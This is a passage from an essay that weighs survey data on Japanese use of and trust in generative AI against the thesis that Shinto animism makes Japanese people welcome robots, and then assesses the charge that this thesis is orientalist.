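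The demand for regulation is harder to judge. The Sasakawa essay cites a 2023 Kyodo News poll in which nearly 70 percent of Japanese people favoured regulating the development of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of people across all 47 countries thought regulation was necessary, though the questions differed. The Japanese also had a low opinion of existing laws. But they attached less importance to assurances that might make them trust an AI system than people in any of the other 16 countries did. They seem to want regulation but not to feel especially strongly about it.

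### Who uses generative AI

Japan's communications ministry asks people every year whether they have ever used a generative AI service at work or in daily life. The latest results are in *個人におけるAI利用* (2026) ("Personal Use of AI"), a chapter of the ministry's July 2026 white paper. The ministry surveyed 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries surveyed, using online panels in January and February, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増* (2026), an article on the results.

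| Have used generative AI | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous survey, aged 20 and over | 26.7% | 68.8% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
| Latest survey, aged 15–69 | 58.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Aged 15–19 | 91.7% | 81.7% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Aged 20–29 | 78.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Aged 30–39 | 56.3% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| Aged 40–49 | 49.0% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 96.2% |
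| Aged 50–59 | 44.2% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 88.5% |
| Aged 60–69 | 33.5% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 86.5% |

The 58.8 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the rise, because the ministry had not surveyed teenagers before. Among people aged 20 and over, the share who had used generative AI still roughly doubled, to 52.2 percent. About three in ten Japanese users use generative AI almost every day, compared with more than four in ten users in each of the other countries.

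Members of online panels are probably keener on AI than other people. Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026) reports a government survey from late 2025 in which fewer than half of high school students who use the internet had tried generative AI. That is far below the white paper's 91.7 percent for ages 15 to 19, and a few months' growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The white paper's figure for adults may be less inflated. A much larger survey, which screened 30,001 people for the Cabinet Office's consumer commission, found that 55 percent of people aged 10 and over used generative AI.

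The commission then questioned 1,442 of the users. According to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増* (2026), an article on the results, more than half trusted generative AI. About 57 percent said it had made their lives better, and 1.5 percent said it had made them worse. About 60 percent worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about losing the ability to think for themselves. Many users must therefore be both satisfied with AI and worried about it.

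Japanese companies have adopted generative AI faster than their staff. MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) cites the white paper's finding that the share of companies using generative AI rose to 86.4 percent in 2025, whereas the year before's white paper had put it at 55.2 percent. In the white paper's chapter on business, *企業等におけるAI利用の進展*, 68.9 percent of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, at least in some areas. That was up from 49.7 percent, but lower than in the United States, Germany or China.

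In Japan, organisations' adoption of AI has grown faster than employees' use of it. The Sasakawa essay cites an OECD survey in which about 19 percent of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55 percent in other countries. Gillespie and colleagues recorded much higher use, presumably because they defined it more broadly, but they also found Japanese employees falling behind. The share of Japanese employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024, while the share who used it themselves rose only from 49 to 51 percent. In the United States, employees' own use rose from 37 to 66 percent.

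### Sceptical, indifferent or undecided?

The reasons Japanese people give for not using AI suggest indifference more than fear. In the ministry's survey, 42.4 percent of Japanese people who had never used a text service such as ChatGPT said they did not need one, and 38.8 percent said they did not know how to use it. American and German non-users were slightly more likely to say they had no need, but fewer than one in five said they did not know how. Only 10.4 percent of Japanese non-users cited worries about leaks, security or safety, compared with 19.9 percent of American non-users.

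The ministry also listed eleven possible uses of AI, such as translation and writing. For every one, more people in Japan than in the other three countries said they had no need to use AI, but the share who said they did not want to was similar. Many Japanese people who had not used AI for a given purpose said they would like to try it or would consider it under certain conditions.

"Indifferent" therefore describes much of the Japanese public better than "sceptical", at least among people over 30. "Sceptical" fits their low trust in AI, but not their low estimate of its risks or their reasons for not using it. "Undecided" fits those who would consider using it. Some people are also making up their minds. When the ministry asked about particular risks of AI, about an eighth of Japanese respondents answered "don't know", down from about a fifth a year earlier. Most of the others saw a risk,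 and three-quarters were concerned about mistaking a fake video, voice or picture for a real one.

These descriptions don't fit young Japanese people. In the ministry's survey, Japanese teenagers were more likely than American teenagers to have used generative AI. They grew up with the same shrines and temples as their parents, so something else must explain the difference between the generations.

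### Why enthusiasm is low

The age of Japan's population, one of the oldest in the world, can't have lowered the ministry's percentages. Older people use AI less, but the percentages are simple averages of the six age groups, so each group has equal weight in every country. Gillespie and colleagues had their oldest sample in Japan, with an average age of 53, and the differences they report between countries remained after they controlled for age and education.

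Language doesn't explain much either. Germans are as likely as Americans to have used generative AI, though English isn't their first language. AI may work less well in Japanese than in German, but nearly all the Japanese teenagers surveyed had used it.

Workplace practice is a more promising explanation. Japan's AI use is furthest behind that of the United States and Germany among people in their thirties, by more than 30 percentage points, and the gap is much smaller among people in their sixties. Most people in their thirties have jobs, and an employer can give them a reason to use AI and show them how. In 2024, Japanese employees gave their organisations' support for AI the lowest rating of the 17 countries studied. Training alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because 21 percent of Japanese respondents in the same study had received some AI training, compared with 20 percent in Germany,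 where AI use is much higher on the ministry's measure.

The Sasakawa essay proposes three causes, which are a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions, and low use combined with concerns about the risks. It argues that people who feel economically insecure notice the dangers of a new technology more than its benefits. That would explain why the Japanese expect little from AI, but not why they see less risk in it than almost anyone else. Economic insecurity may matter more for particular groups. The essay cites research by the economist Masayuki Morikawa, who used a survey of Japanese workers' expectations about AI and robots together and found that younger workers and those on non-standard contracts were more afraid of losing their jobs. This fits the employment explanation for the calm in Japanese factories in the 1980s.

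Low trust in institutions probably plays a part, because large companies and the government are the ones promoting AI in Japan. The essay cites the national identity card as a precedent, since many people resisted it because they distrusted the government. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, Japanese and American respondents both rated AI's trustworthiness at 4.4 out of 7, but the Japanese were less willing to trust it, as one might expect of people who are wary of trusting anything new. But distrust of institutions in Japan is long-standing, so it can't by itself explain why willingness to rely on AI fell so sharply after 2022.

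A tendency to choose cautious answers near the middle of the scale could explain some of Japan's moderate scores for risks and benefits, but not its very low score for knowledge or the figures on use. Saying that one has never tried a chatbot is not a middle answer.

### A tool, a friend or one of the family

The ministry asked one question that bears fairly directly on the animism thesis. It asked what sort of being or thing generative AI is, and people could choose more than one answer from a list.

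| Generative AI is… | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine or tool | 38.3% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| A counsellor | 12.9% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| A friend | 10.9% | 25.3% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| One of the family | 6.2% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 22.1% |
| A colleague | 4.0% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| A lover | 2.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

The Japanese were the least likely of the four nationalities to call generative AI a friend, a colleague or one of the family. They were also less likely than the others to say it felt as close as someone they knew or gave them emotional support. By contrast, advocates of the thesis have described robots in Japan as companions and colleagues.

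Some of this gap may arise because Japanese respondents chose fewer answers from the list. They chose about one and a half each and the Americans about two, so the Japanese figures are lower for most options. Still, Americans were more than twice as likely to choose "friend" and more than three times as likely to choose "one of the family".

The ministry suggests that people may come to feel closer to AI as they use it more, and that the Japanese could therefore catch up. This is plausible, but use can't be the whole explanation. Germans and Americans had used generative AI equally often, yet Americans were much more likely to call it a friend and Germans to call it a counsellor.

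Japanese people also show limited interest in AI as company. About 22 percent had used it for everyday conversation, half of them regularly. But 17.2 percent said they did not want to, the highest share for any of the eleven purposes. Among people under 30, 18.4 percent regularly talked to AI this way, compared with 1.5 percent of people in their sixties. Owners of robot dogs are often over 60, so the Japanese people who enjoy a robot's company may not be the ones who enjoy talking to a chatbot.

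These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which Japanese adults expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did. The results may differ because the experiments asked people to imagine a pleasant conversation, while the ministry asked what AI is to them now. A person could like the idea of a friendly chatbot and still think of the one they use at work as a dictionary, which was the second most common answer in Japan.

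### From chatbots to robots

An advocate of the thesis could reply that none of this concerns robots. Shinto spirits are supposed to live in objects, and nobody can hold a chatbot, name it or take it to a temple. Kitano's version of the thesis strengthens this reply, because she says a tool gains its spirit by staying close to its owner for years. Most Japanese users of generative AI have used it for less than two years and share it with millions of other people.

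But followers of Umesao or Okuno can't easily use this defence, because both extend the thesis to telephones, and Okuno also extends it to computers. If Okuno was right, software that answers in fluent Japanese should have been among the easiest machines for the Japanese to befriend. China fits his East Asian version of the thesis much better than Japan does, although Nigerians and Indians trust AI even more than the Chinese do.

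The polls measure how friendly people feel toward AI, but they provide very little evidence about animist attitudes. None included a question about whether AI has a spirit, and someone who calls it a tool could still believe that tools have spirits. The polls also can't show how respondents would feel about a robot at home. A Japanese person who sees no use for ChatGPT might still love a Lovot robot pet, and an American who calls a chatbot a friend might find an android unbearable. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same national samples about a chatbot, a robot pet and a humanoid robot.

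## Whether the claim is orientalist

Japanese people are less likely than Americans or Germans to call generative AI a friend, yet foreign writers and Japanese engineers still describe Japan as a country where machines have souls. Several anthropologists suspect that this description persists because people enjoy it or profit from it. They call it orientalist. Since Edward Said's 1978 book *Orientalism*, the word has meant describing an Eastern society as the exotic opposite of the West. Other anthropologists have based serious work on techno-animism, and their claims vary more than the charge implies.

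### Toys, kami and French theory

Anne Allison, who made the term widely known, was writing about toys. According to Foster's review of *Millennial Monsters* (2006), she interviewed children, parents and toy executives in Japan and the United States for the book. She argues that an "animist unconscious" runs through Japanese consumer culture, so that spirits, robots and animals share a world with people and a mass-produced object can feel enchanted. She thinks folklore and religion contribute to this sensibility, but companies create much of the enchantment. In passages that the blogger ahorbinski quotes, she draws on Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people credit goods with powers that really come from human labour and relationships. She warns that treating things as lifelike may comfort lonely people but also make them lonelier.

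Kureha sets Allison's work aside, roughly because Allison could be right about Pokémon without telling us much about care robots. The toys' success abroad also complicates her case. One of her examples is the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that "dies" if its owner neglects it. Children in many countries looked after one, evidently without needing a Japanese upbringing. Allison could answer that Japanese companies were exporting the sensibility along with the toy. But then the two countries would differ mainly in their toy makers, and much less in their children.

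Jennifer Robertson makes a far broader claim in her 2010 essay for The American Interest. She puts Shinto first among the cultural reasons why the Japanese see robots as kindly living beings, and says that kami infuse dolls, cars and robots as well as trees and streams. She also draws on the Japanese word *inochi*, "life", which can mean a power that passes from one generation to the next, the time between birth and death, or the most essential quality of something, including a made object such as a puppet. She concludes from this third sense that robots are living things within Shinto.

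Describing a machine as if it were alive is weak evidence that the speaker believes it is. English speakers say a battery has died, and nobody infers that they think it was alive. The Aibo owners Akinori Kubo met were as attached to their robots as anyone in Japan, but they did not say the robots had *inochi* (life).

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that modern Westerners wrongly divide the world into active people and passive things. In *Techno-animism in Japan*, Jensen and Blok (2013) use Japanese examples to extend his ideas beyond what they call his "European-Catholic frame of reference". They try to avoid claims about what anyone believes by writing of a "Shinto cosmogram". A cosmogram is a physical object that gives a whole society a shared model of the cosmos. They end by looking for techno-animist thinking in both East and West. Their philosophical argument relies on Shinto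 only as a source of good ideas, so it could succeed even if most Japanese people disliked robots.

### A belief about other people's beliefs

Gygi's first objection is that techno-animism is "a belief about belief". Scholars believe that the Japanese believe in spirits in machines, and he thinks they have been too eager to believe this. One of his examples is the Yokohama robot priest, which came to be described as a Shinto priest as one scholar borrowed the example from another. Another is the memorial services that Japanese primate laboratories hold for their animals, which Jensen and Blok include in their Shinto cosmogram although the services clearly follow a Buddhist pattern.

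The orientalism objection shows that the evidence for the claim was poor, but the claim could still be true, and researchers can test it by asking people what they believe. Survey results conflict on whether the Japanese are more animist than Americans, and Japanese people asked to rate whether robots have a soul gave low scores on average. On this evidence, the scholars who made the claim were at best partly right and exaggerated a good deal.

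Gygi's second objection is that Robertson projects onto the distant past a modern image of Shinto as a gentle religion in which everything is equal. The history supports Gygi, but his objection refutes only the claim that the belief has continued since ancient times, since people can sincerely hold a belief they learned recently.

Third, he argues that scholars who describe a modern techno-animism built on an ancient animism repeat the government's own picture of Japan as a robot kingdom. He thinks this does political harm, because the government would rather fund care robots than admit immigrants, and a story in which robots belong in Japan but foreigners don't suits that preference. His worry was reasonable in 2018, when he wrote, but nursing homes have since hired many foreign workers, so the story did not keep them out.

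This objection is harder to make against Robertson, who is among the sharpest scholarly critics of the government's robot plans. But her example shows that someone can reject a state's policy and still repeat its account of the national religion.

### How a thing comes to seem alive

Gygi proposes what he calls a technology of animation in place of animism. Animism is a general view about what things are, whereas animation happens between a particular person and a particular thing, through techniques people can learn or through a surprising encounter.

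He arranges his cases along two scales. The first runs from cathexis, where a thing becomes almost part of its user's body, to opacity, where a thing is so closed to us that we imagine it has an inner life. A skilled dancer's fan is at the cathexis end, though it goes back to being a fan when the dancer puts it down. The Buddha statues that some temples never show to worshippers are at the opacity end. The second scale runs from docility to recalcitrance, meaning resistance to what people want.

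Gygi thinks robots often seem most like persons when they resist. In 2008 the director Oriza Hirata staged a short play with human actors and two household robots. He set the actors' positions to the centimetre and their pauses to a fraction of a second, yet most of the audience said afterwards that the robots had a heart or mind. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who worked on the play, attributed this to the precise interaction between robots and actors. Gygi points out that one robot appeared to have a mind of its own when it refused to do the work it was built for. Either explanation could be right, because nobody staged the play with an obedient robot for comparison.

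Two of his other cases show people liking a robot because they think it has no inner life. At a public event, a disabled visitor wept with joy because an android called ASUNA kept looking at them. The visitor often worried about what other people were thinking when they stared, but knew that the android was hiding no judgement. In the other case, a Japanese friend of Gygi's watched small robots fall over and get up again in a London dance show. He found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and wanted nothing from him. These are only two people, but both liked the robots without taking an animist view of them.

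Hirofumi Katsuno reached a similar view of animation in *The Robot's Heart* (2011), a study of amateurs who build two-legged robots for a fighting contest called Robo-One. The builders observe how they shift their own weight and reproduce the movement in the machine, so each robot is a kind of second self. They feel its *kokoro*, or heart, when it moves in a cute, childlike way. As Gygi reports, Katsuno attributes this feeling to the builder's history with the robot, the spectacle of the contest and the talk of living with robots then common in Japan. He also connects it with a sense, after the economic slump of the 1990s, that people could no longer touch one another's hearts.

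Gygi and Katsuno give a much better explanation than general animism of why a person warms to one robot and ignores another. Their work is less helpful for comparing countries, since neither set out to measure how common such experiences are elsewhere. If Japan has more techniques for making objects seem alive than other countries do, or uses them more, that would be a real cultural difference and could support a modest version of the animism thesis.

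### From robot-like workers to friendly animists

Western descriptions of the Japanese have contradicted one another for more than a century. Iwabuchi (1994), in *Complicit exoticism*, quotes a writer named Paalzow, who complained in 1908 that the Japanese worker was "hardly willing to submit himself to the military discipline" of a modern factory, took holidays when he liked, and left if anyone scolded him. By the 1980s, when Japanese cars were taking sales from Detroit, the American media were instead portraying Japanese men as robots who slaved day and night for "Japan, Inc.," as Robertson recalls.

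The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins called this newer image techno-orientalism in *Spaces of Identity* (1995), and Lozano Méndez's *Genealogía del tecno-orientalismo* (2009) credits them with the term. Older orientalism usually presented the East as backward, while techno-orientalism presents it as the future, efficient but not quite human. *Asian Roboticism* (2020) describes the resulting stereotype of Asians as "passive, stoic cogs" who copy and toil. According to *Technologizing Orientalism*, such images helped the West keep seeing itself as the architect of the future and the East as the technology it would build with.

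Gygi observes that about thirty years later, foreign commentators and Japanese officials were using the humanoid robot to portray the Japanese as friendly animists. This kinder portrayal can still be orientalist. In a companion paper, *Corrientes contemporáneas y diversificación del tecno-orientalismo* (2009), Lozano Méndez counts the Western image of Japanese cuteness as techno-orientalist too. The hostile version presented the Japanese as closer to machines than Westerners are because they supposedly had no feelings, and the friendly version does so because they supposedly have feelings for everything.

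Some of these descriptions may have been fair when written, since factory discipline can change a lot in seventy years. But a national character fixed by ancient religion can't explain all of them. Writers seem to have started with the contrast between Japan and the West, then filled it in with whatever was prominent at the time, which was a trade war in the 1980s and Pokémon later.

Iwabuchi's main subject is self-orientalism, in which people in Japan adopt the exotic image themselves. He calls the exoticism complicit in his title because it gives Westerners a fascinating opposite and lets the Japanese see their nation as unique. The story also requires a simplified picture of the West. In Nautilus' *How Human Is Human*, Ishiguro says that Europeans think humans are special and definable, whereas the Japanese can feel humanity in natural things, for instance at a shrine. Yet in 2017 he had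 dismissed the supposed link between robots and Shinto.

Self-orientalism can be sincere. White and Katsuno noticed that many people who speak of a Japanese feeling for living things, including the Aibo priest Bungen Ōi, take some satisfaction in calling it uniquely Japanese. It can also be commercially useful. They cite Sony's robotics chief, Izumi Kawanishi, who described the new aibo's cloud storage in flattering religious terms, saying that the robot's essence is on the servers that host its *honzon*, the word for a temple's principal object of worship.

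### What praise of animism can hide

Kureha warns against praising techno-animism as a national advantage, partly because the praise can distract attention from what is wrong with Japanese robotics. Kureha cites Robertson's finding that engineers who gave their robots a gender copied stereotypes about men's and women's work without seeing any risk. When Robertson asked about women's employment, the engineers often cut her off by saying that her way of thinking was Western.

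This is good evidence that contrasting Japan with the West can stop an awkward conversation. It is weaker evidence against talk of animism in particular, because the engineers apparently didn't need it to change the subject. Kureha gives no case in which praise of techno-animism prevented a reform.

The other danger is that such praise encourages people to treat robots like animals. The psychologist Sherry Turkle fears that people will come to prefer undemanding robots to one another and lose some of their capacity for empathy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks a robot that seems to love its owner is a deception. Kureha takes both worries seriously but thinks there is little evidence for Turkle's. As for Sparrow's, many people who act as if a robot had a mind say, when asked, that it doesn't, so they seem to be pretending rather than deceived. Children and people with dementia may believe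 the robot has a mind, and need more protection.

Kureha therefore recommends dealing with particular harms as they arise, which seems sensible, and advises Japanese roboticists, for their own sake, to stop promoting the thesis. In Japan, parents who disliked video games readily accepted a poorly supported theory that games damage the brain. A similar scare about robots is easy to imagine, and roboticists would find it hard to answer if they had spread unfounded claims in their own favour.

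### Marketing and truth

A claim can be useful to somebody and still be true. But if ministries, exporters and magazines would say that the Japanese love robots whether or not it was true, then hearing them say it gives us almost no reason to believe it, however often they repeat it. A survey that could have found the opposite is much better evidence.

Some critics overcorrect. The blogger ahorbinski, who thinks Japan simply entered a new kind of capitalism before other countries did, admits to being "allergic to culture as a primary causal factor in anything", which is a preference rather than an argument. Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel?*, more carefully describes culture as a set of interpretations that people use to support what they do, rather than an objective fact. This fits Šabanović's finding that engineers reworked old traditions to explain new robots. But if people in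 two countries interpret the same robot differently on average, that difference is a fact. Japanese participants objected more than Americans to the mistreatment of robots, and treated an AI more fairly when doing so cost them money. These differences need an explanation, though religion may not be part of it.

Japanese engineering has also differed in some respects. White and Katsuno describe a 1985 report, sponsored by the games company Namco, that defined an emotional robot as one that satisfies people's emotional desires, reads their emotions and has an emotion of its own. Ten years later Rosalind Picard of MIT, whom English-language writers usually credit with founding affective computing, set out aims very similar to the second and third, but did not include the first. Namco's interest in amusing people could explain that first aim without reference to Shinto.

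Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive, and Kureha accepts part of the evidence for Japanese animism, so neither overcorrects in this way.

White and Katsuno agree with the critics about "Japanese animism" but worry that scholars who treat it as a puzzle to solve will explain away the affection people feel for robots. Gray thinks it is a mistake either to ignore culture altogether or to assume that Shinto automatically leads people to accept robots. Gray sees culture as material that people use, dispute and change.

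Gray's best example is Robot Friendly, a volunteer scheme that gives shops a blue sticker if customers may bring their robots inside. Its ambassador is an older man in Tokyo who lives with a Lovot named Sakura. He says he feels that she has a heart, and that he knows a computer created it. He also thinks the Japanese may be more willing than other people to accept a robot into the family, citing the cartoon cat Doraemon as a reason. But the scheme exists because owners were staying at home, unsure whether a café would welcome the robot or other customers would complain. These owners evidently do not assume that the people around them share an animist acceptance of robots.

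Gray's broader comparison is less convincing. Gray contrasts a Western "imaginary" of robots that replace people with a Japanese one of robots that live alongside them. Much of the Japanese evidence comes from an exhibition, a volunteer scheme and a government vision for 2050, while some of the Western evidence comes from Gray's job at a robot company. An exhibition will nearly always give a more generous picture of robots than a workplace. Japan's policy on care technology also aims to save labour.

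### Animism in the ethics of AI

Writers on the ethics of robots and AI have also appealed to Japan. Joi Ito's 2018 essay used Shinto to argue against placing humans at the centre of everything. In the same year, the philosopher David Gunkel criticised British principles that describe robots as tools, though very special ones, and hold humans responsible for what robots do. According to Kureha, Gunkel argued that this view seems right from a Western standpoint but that treating it as universal would be ethnocentric. Gunkel's counterexample was Japan, where the city of Nanto had given the robot seal Paro a family register.

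Gunkel is right that people who write rules for the whole world should check whether others share their assumptions. But Paro's certificate probably had no legal force, so it is poor evidence of a different moral outlook. Gunkel relied on an exotic story about Japan while trying to avoid one kind of ethnocentrism.

Even if every Japanese person saw a soul in robots, it would not follow that robots have souls, or that a manufacturer is any less responsible for an accident. An ethicist who wants to treat machines as more than tools has to give reasons that would persuade people who don't hold animist beliefs.

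Some defenders accept this. Gray says that other societies need not adopt Shinto and can look in their own traditions for ways to see artificial beings as worth caring for. Yoneyama discusses animism as a philosophy in the films of Hayao Miyazaki, who says he worked it out over the twelve years he spent on his comic *Nausicaä*. Miyazaki's concern is with nature, and he plainly did not absorb his view just by being Japanese, since it took him twelve years to develop. People can judge such a philosophy on its merits, whether or not other Japanese people share it.

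### Which versions the charge defeats

The charge of orientalism most weakens the version that Shuro Nakajima and many journalists repeat, in which ancient religion formed a single Japanese mind that welcomes robots, while Christianity formed a single Western mind that fears them. This version drew much of its support from being familiar, and the charge explains how it could have become familiar without being true. Robertson's statement that robots are alive within Shinto fails for a related reason, since she attributes to a whole religion a belief that few of its worshippers seem to have expressed.

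The charge of orientalism gives no reason to doubt narrower claims, such as that more Japanese than American students say a thing can have a soul, or that temple rites help some owners part with a robot dog. Allison's argument about toys needs better evidence that Japanese consumers differ from others, but she never claimed that nursing homes would welcome robots. Jensen and Blok should correct their Japanese examples, but they can keep their disagreement with Latour.
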